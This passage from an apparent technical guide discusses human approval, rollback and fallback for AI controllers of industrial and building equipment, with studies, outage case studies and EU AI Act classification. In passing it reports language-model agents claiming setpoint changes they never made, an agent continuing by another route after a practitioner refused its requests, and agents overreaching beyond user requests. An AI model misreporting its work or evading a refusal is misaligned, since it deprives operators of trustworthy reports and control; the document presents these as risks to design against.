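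Suppose a warning comes 8 minutes ahead of a predicted fault. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice it and 3 to check it, and the process needs 4 to respond. The total is 9 minutes, so approval comes a minute too late even if the prediction is right and the operator makes no mistake. If showing the relevant readings on one screen cut the check to 90 seconds, the process would respond with 30 seconds to spare.

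Two other arrangements save time by letting the system act without an answer. With a veto window, the system announces a command and sends it after a fixed time unless somebody blocks it. Under supervision with override, the system acts at once, and a person can replace its command with one that takes precedence. Both are forms of automatic mode. With the same 8-minute warning, they compare as follows:

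| Arrangement | Command goes out | Process has responded | Operator finishes checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Minute 5 | Minute 9, too late | Minute 5 |
| Veto within 4 minutes | Minute 4 | Minute 8, just in time | Minute 5 |
| Supervision with override | Minute 0 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |

The veto window here can be at most 4 minutes, and the operator has only 2 minutes left after noticing the announcement. That is enough time to block an obvious mistake but not to do a 3-minute check. Under supervision, the operator finishes the check after the process has responded, so it helps only if an override can still reverse the effect.

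Requests can also queue. If they arrive at random and each takes 3 minutes to check, a new request waits on average about 20 seconds at four requests an hour, 90 seconds at ten, and 6 minutes at 16. A 6-minute wait uses up most of an 8-minute warning before the check begins. In a real upset the waits would be longer, because requests would arrive in bursts.

### When nobody answers

The operator may be away from the desk or dealing with another alarm when the system requests approval. Every request therefore needs an expiry time and a default for the system to follow if no one answers by then. CISA comes closest to this subject when it recommends failsafe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control, but this doesn't settle what to do about the risk that prompted the request.

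The right default depends on what the equipment does:

| Request | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a badge at an office entrance | Leave the badge working and alert a guard | A wrong suspension locks out someone who belongs there |
| Suspend a badge at a vault | Refuse entry but keep the exit free | A delay costs little and a theft costs a lot |
| Reduce an isolation room's exhaust | Keep the exhaust running | Contaminated air could escape |
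| Raise an office's airflow before a meeting | Raise it | A mistake wastes a little energy |
| Slow a production line at a 15% risk of a fault | Slow it, if the product tolerates that | With the factory's earlier figures, slowing gains 5,500 dollars on average |
| Stop the same line at the same risk | Don't stop it, and call a supervisor | Stopping loses 6,500 dollars on average |

The two rows for the production line concern the same alarm, so a system shouldn't have a single default such as "do nothing" or "go ahead". Each default should also be a command that the safety layer would accept without human approval.

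A late answer to an approval request can be as bad as none. If an operator returns after 40 minutes and approves opening a valve, conditions in the process may have changed. The system should cancel expired requests, take new readings and ask again if the risk remains.

### Approval in an accelerator control room

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes an approval workflow that runs in a real control room. Osprey is a framework for building agents that operate complex facilities. One of its uses is at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations.

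In the paper's example, an operator asks for a test of the machine's insertion devices, magnet arrays with an adjustable gap. The agent must look up the widest and narrowest gaps of the last three days, then write a script that moves each device from one to the other and back while measuring the height of the beam. The request asks for 30 gap settings, with a 5-second pause and five measurements at each. The work proceeds in this order:

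1. A language model turns the conversation into a defined task and selects the tools it needs.
2. It writes a complete plan before using any of them, with the inputs and outputs of every step.
3. The operator inspects the plan and can approve, edit or reject individual steps.
4. The agent retrieves the past readings and writes the measurement script.
5. Before any step that would move the machine, it stops and shows the operator what it is about to run. The operator again approves, edits or rejects.
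6. After approval, it continues from the point where it stopped, because the software saved its state.

An operator who sees the whole plan first can notice a bad step five before approving step one, which isn't possible when the agent asks about each action as it comes up.

The example also has no deadline. An expert would need a couple of hours to prepare the scan by hand, so ten minutes of review adds little delay, and if nobody answers, the experiment waits. Neither is true of a predicted motor failure, because the motor may fail before anyone responds. A plant that copied step 6 would also have to read its sensors again before resuming, because the equipment can change after the software's state is saved.

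Operators can switch plan review on and off with a typed command, but at this site every step that controls the machine needs approval. Hellert and colleagues present one completed scan and don't count how often operators edited or rejected a step. The scan shows that the workflow runs on a working accelerator, but not how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

### Accepting wrong advice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks that were too hard to automate, plus the job of watching everything else. Operators then have to take over in the most difficult situations, with little recent practice.

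A related problem is automation bias, a term from aviation research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its wrong advice. In medicine, a meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice from decision-support software made an incorrect judgment 26% more likely.

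*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A control system that has worked well for months would build its operators' trust in a similar way, though the 30% error rate in the last 40 mammograms is far higher than operators would accept in a plant.

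Some evidence suggests that people do not always over-rely on automated advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks, and the bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

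So experienced operators won't necessarily approve whatever the AI proposes without checking it. But the mammogram experiment shows that experts can do this in their own field, and of these studies it most closely resembles the case of a trusted system that suddenly starts to fail.

### Losing track of the process

Control-room experiments have tested the effects of good advice. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had 48 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. About half had an AI assistant that named the fault and recommended actions.

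In two of the three scenarios, the people with the assistant reacted faster and performed better than those without it. But they scored lower when researchers interrupted them with questions about the state of the plant. In questionnaires after each scenario, both groups rated their awareness about the same. An approver who has lost track of the process may not realise it, so asking operators whether they feel well informed may not reveal the problem.

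In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator with 92 participants in four groups, each with one more form of support than the last. Adding the AI assistant again cut reaction and recovery times in the two simpler scenarios. In the third, an overheating reactor with a flood of alarms, its only significant effect was that participants acknowledged more alarms. Filtering out the less important alarms, without any AI, did reduce errors in that scenario.

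The two papers share a simulator and most of their researchers, so they count as one line of evidence, and they tested students rather than experienced operators. Still, the assistant helped least during alarm floods, when an approval step is under the most strain. CISA warns that an AI can add false alarms to the flood.

There is less evidence on manual skill. CISA warns that staff may lose the skills they need when the AI fails, but gives no measurements. The concern is reasonable. Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year and five shift teams, so each team handles about 40. If an AI takes over 95% of them, each team handles only the two that the AI couldn't solve. Regular manual operation or simulator drills would have to replace the other 38.

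### Approving out of habit

Most recent research on approval fatigue concerns AI agents on computers, not in industrial plants. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, users had switched to approving everything automatically, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. In interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

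In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% of the overreaching ones got through.

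A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask", so they saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they let through 60% of the excessive actions. Reducing the number of prompts therefore doesn't by itself make people more careful. The participants were supervising emails and purchases, with no physical danger, and trained operators may well do better.

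Approval can also do harm by stopping good commands. Suppose a controller submits 1,000 commands, of which 20 are wrong. An approver who blocks 60% of the wrong ones, as Yan's participants did, and refuses 2% of the right ones will stop 12 wrong commands and about 20 right ones. Approval is then worthwhile only if letting a wrong command through does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as blocking a right one, which is certainly true for the valve on a reactor's cooling water but may not be for small changes to an office fan.

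### The dispute over active control

CISA and its partner agencies want people involved when AI controls equipment. They argue that operators add context and catch errors, and that being involved keeps them in practice for emergencies. The mammogram and control-room experiments weaken the argument about catching errors but not the one about practice.

The main argument against having people review every adjustment is the time it would take. A controller that acts every five minutes, as Google's cooling system did, makes 288 decisions a day. Spending three minutes checking each one would take more than 14 hours. Google's operators had complained about the manual work even when the AI only gave recommendations.

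Yokogawa promotes direct AI control, while another vendor, Emerson, argues in *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) that the most valuable industrial uses of AI support operators and leave them in charge. Emerson sells control systems, so it has a commercial interest in this view. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes one such tool for power-grid control rooms, GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line and leaves the choice to them.

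CISA doesn't ask for human approval of every command. When an AI changes control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state as triggers for a person to step in. Some coding tools already work this way, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The agent acts freely inside a closed-off area and asks for approval only to act outside it. In a plant, the AI could move a setpoint within its permitted range and request approval to go beyond it.

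Another design requires human approval when the model's confidence is low. That would fail in the timber kiln, where the model relies on a drifting sensor and the drift would not lower its confidence in the forecast.

Liu and Xu recommend matching autonomy to risk, with people making the final decision in high-risk cases. This leaves out speed. A press with a hand inside it is a high-risk case, and no approval could come in time. The choice depends on both:

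| | Enough time for a proper check | Too little time |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, easy to reverse | Supervision or a veto window | Automatic action within fixed limits |
| Serious harm or hard to reverse | Approval before action | Fixed protective logic, with no decision left to the AI |

### What an approver needs

During the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant, the interface hid the reactor's actual state from operators, according to *Bring Buttons Back* (2026). A light on the panel showed that the system had sent the command to close a relief valve. The operators thought the light meant that the valve was closed, but it had stuck open.

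An approver who sees only the AI's summary is in a similar position, and language-model agents have reported setpoint changes they never made. So at least one reading should come from outside the AI's data. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and with their own senses. A technician who holds a hand near a reportedly overheating motor gets independent evidence within seconds.

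*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that a request should restate what the user wanted, refer to the exact action, explain the combined consequence and make claims that the approver can check. The combined consequence matters because harmless-looking steps can add up, like the ten small moves that close a valve. For the motor on the oven belt, a good request might contain:

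| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact command | Slow the belt from 2 to 1.5 m/min |
| Effect on the process | Each product heats for 6.7 minutes instead of 5 |
| The model's evidence | 15% risk of motor failure today, from vibration data |
| Independent reading | Motor temperature from a separate sensor, 61 °C, normal for this load |
| Deadline | Expires at 14:06 |
| If nobody answers | The belt keeps its speed and the system calls the shift supervisor |

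The normal temperature gives the operator a reason to send someone to check the bearing, but it doesn't disprove the prediction, since a worn bearing can vibrate before it heats up.

Labels need the same care as readings. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) recorded 22 errors in 518 tasks in an experiment with digital control-room displays, often because names or codes looked alike. If approvers looking up readings made errors at the same rate, about 4%, an approver who had to look up three would get at least one wrong in about 12% of requests. Each request should therefore link directly to the right instrument.

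The order in which operators see information may also matter. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers to difficult questions adopted the wrong ones more often than not. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer didn't show this pattern. If the time budget allows, an approval screen could therefore ask the operator to judge the motor's condition from the readings before showing the AI's proposal.

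Rejecting a request should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A rejection also has to cover other commands that would have the same outcome. After one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route. In a plant, if an operator refused a request to close a valve, the AI could lower a setpoint so that the local controller closes it.

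*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes sending people a sample of automatically handled cases so that they stay used to judging them. This is still untested. A plant could also mix known bad proposals into simulator drills to measure how many its operators catch, and log how long each approval takes. If a check should take three minutes but approvals regularly take five seconds, operators probably aren't doing the check.

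## Rollback, fallback and what cannot be undone

How strictly a plant should review a command depends partly on whether somebody can reverse it. "Rollback complete" in a log could refer to any of four operations:

| Operation | Example | What can still be wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a command | Clearing the AI's slot in a fan's priority array | The fan follows the next command in line, which may also be a bad one |
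| Restoring a configuration | Reloading last week's model, setpoints or firewall rules | Equipment stays where the newer version put it until a new command arrives |
| Fallback | A fixed rule or a person takes over from the AI | The new controller starts from whatever state the AI left |
| Returning the process to its earlier condition | An overheated room cools down again | Any damage done in the meantime |

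Software can withdraw a command, restore a configuration or hand over control in seconds, but the process it controls takes longer to recover and sometimes never does. For this reason, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), which proposes a way to run experiments across software and physical equipment, separates digital rollback from physical compensation. A database can return to a saved state, but after a robot collision people can only take further action to deal with the consequences.

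### Waiting for a room to cool

In the Korean live runs, the software restored the original setpoint after every run and read it back. The chamber's temperature, with its time constant of about three hours, followed much more slowly. If the chamber is $x_0$ degrees too warm when the setpoint returns to normal, the deviation $t$ hours later is

$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{-t/3}$$

Suppose an AI has left the chamber 1 °C too warm:

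| Time since the setpoint was restored | Share of the deviation left | Chamber too warm by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 0.72 °C |
| 3 hours | 37% | 0.37 °C |
| 9 hours | 5% | 0.05 °C |

The log would show success within seconds, but an experiment started an hour later would still run in a chamber 0.7 °C too warm. Similarly, both of Joo and Kim's failed runs began in a chamber that was still warm from other researchers' daytime experiments. Humidity recovers much faster in the same plant, so after a rollback some quantities can return to normal hours before others.

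Correcting a wrong setpoint early greatly reduces its effect. If the setpoint would eventually warm the chamber by 1 °C but is corrected after an hour, the chamber warms by 0.28 °C, and 0.20 °C of that remains an hour after the correction.

An operator can also speed up recovery by temporarily cooling the chamber. If the plant can cool the chamber as strongly as the mistake heated it, the 1 °C deviation disappears in about two hours. The operator then has to restore the normal setpoint at the right moment, or the chamber gets too cold. The cooling is a new command with its own risks, and a limit on total change might block it.

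### Effects that stay

Some effects don't fade at all:

| Wrong action | After the correction | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing an oven belt | The belt runs at full speed | Burnt products |
| Cutting an isolation room's exhaust | Air flows inwards again | Infection in anyone who breathed the contaminated air |
| Drying timber too fast | The humidity is right again | Cracks in the boards |
| Starting a compressor too often | The compressor runs steadily | Wear from every start |
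| Stopping a line for a false alarm | The line restarts | Lost production |

Other effects are reversible only for a while. On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centres near Sydney, and the dip in voltage shut down their chillers. The failure involved ordinary equipment and automation, not AI. According to Microsoft, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, 13 chillers didn't restart by themselves, so staff went to the roofs to restart them one by one. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the cooling loop was so hot that the chillers' own protection blocked a restart.

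Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney* reports that those five were all the working chillers for two data halls. Microsoft shut both halls down to protect the hardware, and some services were offline for up to 46 hours. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* adds that heat still damaged some storage hardware.

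With hypothetical timings of 10 minutes per restart and 85 minutes before the water gets too hot, one team can restart only eight of the 13 chillers in time, while two teams can restart all 13 in 70 minutes. A drill of manual operation should measure how long a restart takes and how long the water takes to get too hot. It should use the night shift's staffing, because a drill with the full day crew would not show whether the night shift has enough people. CISA also tells operators to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and incident procedures, and the crew can practise these.

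### Saved baselines

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly undoing an AI agent's action in software. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have permission to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. In a plant, the last condition usually fails within seconds, because a valve acts on a new setpoint as soon as it arrives.

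Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after the agent has changed it. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, and left overlapping edits unresolved.

Rolling back an AI's setpoint changes can also erase a later change made by a person. Suppose an AI raises a supply temperature from 17 to 20 °C at 09:00, and a technician changes it to 18 °C at 11:00 for an experiment. If someone rolls back the AI's changes at noon, the setpoint returns to 17 °C and the technician's change is lost. The software should restore the old value only if the setpoint is still 20 °C, and otherwise ask a person.

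An undo procedure that usually works can also fail in unusual cases. In the same study, the documented way to undo a change in Git, a version-control program, didn't restore everything if a merge was in progress. A saved baseline can go out of date too. Ventilation settings saved in July may be wrong for January.

Ali and colleagues designed their hotel controller to learn every night and to replace its model file if the new version scores well enough. Rolling back means copying the old file into place. The valves would still return only gradually because of the rate limit. The software also won't start if a saved model doesn't fit the program. Otherwise a model could start again from random values and output noise while appearing to work normally.

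Language-model agents are mostly worse prepared for rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, especially for effects outside the agent. An agent can trace and repair the results of a bad record only if it logged each action, and the records it relied on, at the time. For equipment, the log should also contain the value before each command.

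### Changes that revert unless confirmed

A network engineer who changes a router's settings can accidentally cut off the connection needed to fix them. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes a safeguard in which the device applies the change temporarily. It automatically restores the previous configuration unless it receives a confirmation within 600 seconds, or another period the engineer has chosen. The timer runs on the device, so the rollback works even if the engineer has lost the connection.

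Under NETCONF, the standard protocol behind this feature, a lost connection normally triggers the rollback at once, before the timer runs out. Engineers can prevent this by marking a change as persistent, in which case it is undone only if the timer expires or somebody cancels it (Kent, 2019, *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*). *Is there a problem with confirmed commits?* (IETF, 2019), a message on the standards body's mailing list, points out that another user's lock on the configuration can block the confirmation. If the lock outlasts the timer, the device undoes a change that worked.

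Physical equipment is harder to check because it responds slowly. Ten minutes after a setpoint change, the Korean chamber has completed about 5% of its response. If the aim is 0.6 °C of warming, it has warmed by only 0.03 °C, so a confirmation at this point shows only that the command arrived. A better rule would check after an hour whether the chamber has warmed by about 0.17 °C, the 28% expected by then.

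The old value may also no longer be safe. Suppose a controller raises an isolation room's exhaust because an infectious patient has arrived. If nobody confirms the change before the timer expires, an automatic rollback would lower the exhaust with the patient still in the room. The system should therefore switch to a safe state, which isn't always the previous one.

### Taking over without a jump

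When a simpler controller takes over from an AI, its first command can differ sharply from the AI's last one. This can happen with a PID controller because it keeps adding up past errors while it isn't in control. Suppose an AI holds an office at 20.5 °C overnight with the heating valve 40% open, while the standby controller's setpoint is 21 °C. The standby controller measures a 0.5 °C shortfall that its output can't correct. If it adds 10 percentage points per degree per hour, its output climbs from 40 to 80% in eight hours, and the valve jumps to 80% at the handover.

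The usual way to prevent a sudden jump when control switches is "bumpless transfer". The standby controller keeps adjusting its stored error so that its output equals the valve's actual position. MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer Between Manual and PID Control* simulates a switch from manual to automatic control. The process stayed on its setpoint with this tracking and swung far from it without.

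Many industrial controllers do this automatically. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* explains that its controller calculates the stored error backwards from the present output. This calculation requires the value of that output, so if an AI bypasses the controller and writes directly to the valve, the controller cannot match the valve's position unless a signal reports it.

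Controllers with more complex internal states need a more general switching method. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) runs two controllers in parallel. At the switch, it sets the new controller's internal state to the one that best fits the turbine's recent inputs and outputs.

A smooth handover to a fallback controller can preserve the problem that triggered it. ISA Interchange, an automation society's blog, quotes the engineer Brian Hrankowsky as saying that 99% of people in the plants Hrankowsky knows use "bumpless" to mean that the setpoint changes to match the current reading. If an AI lets a server room reach 29 °C and the fallback controller takes over this way, it will hold the room at 29 °C until an operator or a program restores the proper setpoint. If the room is close to a dangerous temperature, the cooling should go to full power immediately.

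Google's cooling system switched smoothly to its ordinary rules, but smooth transfers differ, so an operator copying it should check which kind the equipment provides.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automation can also damage the records it needs to recover. This happened at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes rule-based automation and mentions no AI.

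DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs look up its network addresses in name records. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for these records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. The failure took these steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusual delays.
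2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, wrote its old plan over the new one.
5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the active one, and with it every address for the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

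The deletion also left the records inconsistent, which stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the records by hand. Comparing the plans' ages in the same step as the write would have stopped the slow Enactor. A human approval can likewise be out of date by the time the system acts on it.

Fixing the records took 2 hours and 37 minutes. The services that depended on them took much longer:

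| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The database's addresses disappear |
| 2:25 am | Staff restore the records |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit requests and begin restarting the software that manages AWS's servers |
| 5:28 am | New virtual machines start again, but a backlog soon delays their network settings |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines |
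| 1:50 pm | Virtual machines work normally |
| 4:05 am, 21 October | Staff restore the last affected data-warehouse clusters |

The server-management software must hold a current lease, a temporary claim, on a physical server before it can start new virtual machines there. Many leases expired during the outage. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and cleared the queues by restarting the software.

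Later in the AWS outage, automatic health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. The results alternated between failure and success, so the software kept removing healthy load balancers and putting them back. Switching off this protective automation fixed the connection errors. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage also crippled the messenger Signal for hours.

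AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove and to add tests of server lease recovery. A large building could face a similar backlog if all its cooling units restarted at once after a shutdown and overloaded the chillers, so a recovery plan should restart them in groups.

### Staged release

Releasing a controller in stages limits how much anyone has to undo. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the method, suggests testing a controller on held-out data, then under stress in a simulator, then on replayed data in a digital twin (a software copy of the real system). The new controller then runs in shadow mode beside the existing one, before controlling a small part of the system in a canary release. Full release follows only after the team has tested rollback and monitoring.

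Canaries are good at finding common faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose a new controller causes a serious fault in each unit once every 100 weeks on average. Running it on four units for two weeks gives an 8% chance of seeing the fault. Running it on 104 units for two weeks raises the chance to 88% but exposes the whole building. Four units also put little load on a shared chiller, so a canary can miss problems that appear only when all units change their demand together. A canary run in May also can't test how the controller handles frost.

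The hotel controller can move a unit from shadow mode to active control after at least five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40%, and it automatically returns the unit to shadow mode if the measured rate reaches 60%. The violations are probably breaches of the comfort limits. If so, a unit could breach them more than half the time and remain in active control, so a hotel would probably want a stricter threshold.

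### The dispute over shadow mode

Zech and colleagues state that shadow deployment does not work for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They recommend simulation first, then cautious deployment with close monitoring. Ali and colleagues instead use shadow deployment as the first stage in a real building.

Zech and colleagues give no detailed reason, but the main one is that a building responds only to the commands it receives. Suppose the existing controller holds a room at 22 °C with the cooling valve 60% open, while the shadow controller suggests 50% every five minutes. The room stays at 22 °C, so nothing in the log looks wrong. Had the shadow controller been in charge, the room would have warmed, and we can't tell from the log whether the controller would then have opened the valve further or let the room get hot.

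Ali and colleagues largely agree. They say shadow running provides evidence about the advice, but evidence about outcomes requires an active pilot. They calculate that a pilot would need about four weeks to measure a 10% energy saving to within half its size, with 68% confidence, and about four months for a 5% saving.

Shadow running in the hotel still produced useful findings. The controller's suggestions jumped between extremes on room cooling units of a kind it had never trained on. The fan was off in 23% of those units' readings, although the fans had always been on in the historical data. The energy meter needed repair, so nobody could judge savings yet. The controller answered in under 0.2 seconds during the trial, and none of its commands reached a valve.

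Simulators can also be wrong. The team's first simulator, built from past records, got the effect of the valve on energy use backwards for 26 of 45 units at a second hotel, an error the team later corrected. Records show open valves in hot rooms, and a simulator can learn that pattern without learning that an open valve cools the room. It would therefore be a mistake to skip shadow mode or to treat a clean shadow log as proof that the controller is safe.

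Shadow mode tests predictions better than it tests control. While nobody acts on a model's forecasts of motor failures, the forecasts don't affect whether the motors fail, so a plant should compare them with actual failures before it lets the forecasts trigger changes to the motors.

### An undo plan before the change

In November 2026 the Finnish electronics site ETN reported the views of Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business at the IT company Advania. Lindfors argues that before an AI makes a change, it must present a plan for undoing it, in case the change causes a fault or worsens an existing one. Lindfors says the AI should start with tasks whose possible effects people can manage, and get more freedom as those tasks go well. Many critical sites already require a second expert to check changes made by a human, and Lindfors wants comparable control over changes made by an AI.

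Lindfors was talking about industrial networks, where restoring the old settings often solves most of the problem. For a physical process, the plan also has to cover the recovery. If an AI wanted to raise the Korean chamber's supply air by 3 °C, its plan might contain:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Earlier value | 17 °C, saved before the change |
| Reason to undo | The chamber is more than 0.3 °C warmer after an hour, when about 0.17 °C is expected |
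| Who restores it | The safety layer, even if the AI has stopped |
| Recovery time | 37% of the warming is left after three hours and 5% after nine |
| What can't be undone | Any experiment that the warmth spoils |

Lindfors also describes a later stage in which monitoring would detect a mistake and another AI would correct it. That could work well for a faulty network rule. In the chamber, the second AI would still have to wait hours for the temperature to recover. If both AIs relied on the same records, one corrupted record could also disable them both, as one did with Amazon's three Enactors. Lindfors knows of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval.

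## Laws, standards and responsibility

Most of the safeguards described so far, such as authority tables, rate limits and undo plans, are good engineering practice. The law may also require them, depending on where the equipment is, what it does and when its supplier put it on the market.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published its guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is the most direct official statement on the subject, but it creates no legal duties.

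Its firmest warning is against letting large language models make safety decisions, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so cutting the exhaust of an isolation room is a safety decision, but choosing an office temperature isn't. The wording, "AI such as LLMs", leaves it unclear whether the warning also covers other learned models, like a reinforcement learning controller.

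Operators are advised to limit active AI control without a person involved and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The advice includes no numbers, so each operator has to choose its own.

CISA advises plants to prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no lasting access to the plant's network. An advisory system can work that way, but the advice fits closed-loop control badly because a controller has to send commands back. A plant that follows it would have to run the controller inside its own network or build a narrow, audited path for commands.

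Under the guidance, operators should also use contracts to require vendors to disclose which AI features a product contains and where the models run, to report signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action, and to let the operator switch AI features off.

### When EU law treats a controller as high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, whose suppliers must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and allow for human oversight. A controller can count as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the infrastructure it serves.

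The product route applies when the AI is a safety component of a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and the product requires a third-party assessment before sale. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, clarified that a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them.

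The second half of that definition matters most for ordinary controllers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety purpose, but the software is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that only adjusts heating schedules to a household's habits is not a safety component if its failure could cause nothing worse than discomfort or a higher bill.

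The Commission's examples of safety components in factories include a camera system that slows or stops a robot when a person enters its cell. Software that predicts wear can also qualify if neglected maintenance could injure someone. A model that monitors the brake on a press would therefore probably qualify, but one that monitors a conveyor motor only to avoid lost production probably would not, unless its failure could also cause a fire.

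Some laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply official standards that cover all the safety requirements. The Commission's draft still treats those products as requiring third-party assessment, so a manufacturer can't always avoid the high-risk label by assessing its own product.

The infrastructure route covers safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the operator must also be an officially designated "critical entity", so the same software falls outside this route if its operator lacks that designation.

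The European Commission classes a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not a system that warns a grid control room of a coming outage. This is partly because the warning system is one precaution among several, takes no action itself, and wouldn't cause an outage if it were wrong. A version that switched loads by itself could cause one, so that reasoning wouldn't cover it. But advisory systems can still be high-risk. In McCann FitzGerald's summary, these include software that detects anomalies in grid data to help monitor critical functions such as shutdown procedures.

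The infrastructure route excludes software used solely for cybersecurity. A tool that automatically isolates a waterworks' control-room computer could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a mistake would leave the operators unable to see the process. But the Commission's draft allows a cybersecurity component to count under the product route if its failure would endanger people or property.

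These examples are useful, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

### Is building AI low-risk?

Under the AI Act, a system's classification depends on what it is for and what its failure could do. The Act has no category for buildings, so Zech and colleagues are wrong to write that it "classifies building AI as low-risk" because serious failures in buildings are rare.

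The practical result is usually the same for the systems Zech and colleagues studied, because the Commission expects most AI in smart thermostats to fall outside the definition of a safety component. However, it says thermostats and smart door locks can fall inside the definition, depending on their design and foreseeable use, especially by children and vulnerable people. The Commission also lists AI that times lift doors as a possible safety component.

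Systems outside the high-risk category can still be dangerous. For example, if an energy-saving controller for a hospital isolation room failed, it could spread an infection, so the controller could be a safety component of the ventilation unit. But the product route to high-risk status also requires third-party assessment, which a ventilation unit normally doesn't need. Hospital ventilation isn't on the infrastructure list either. The controller would probably not be high-risk under the Act, although it is more dangerous than some systems that are.

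### The dates

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The machinery and liability rules have their own dates:
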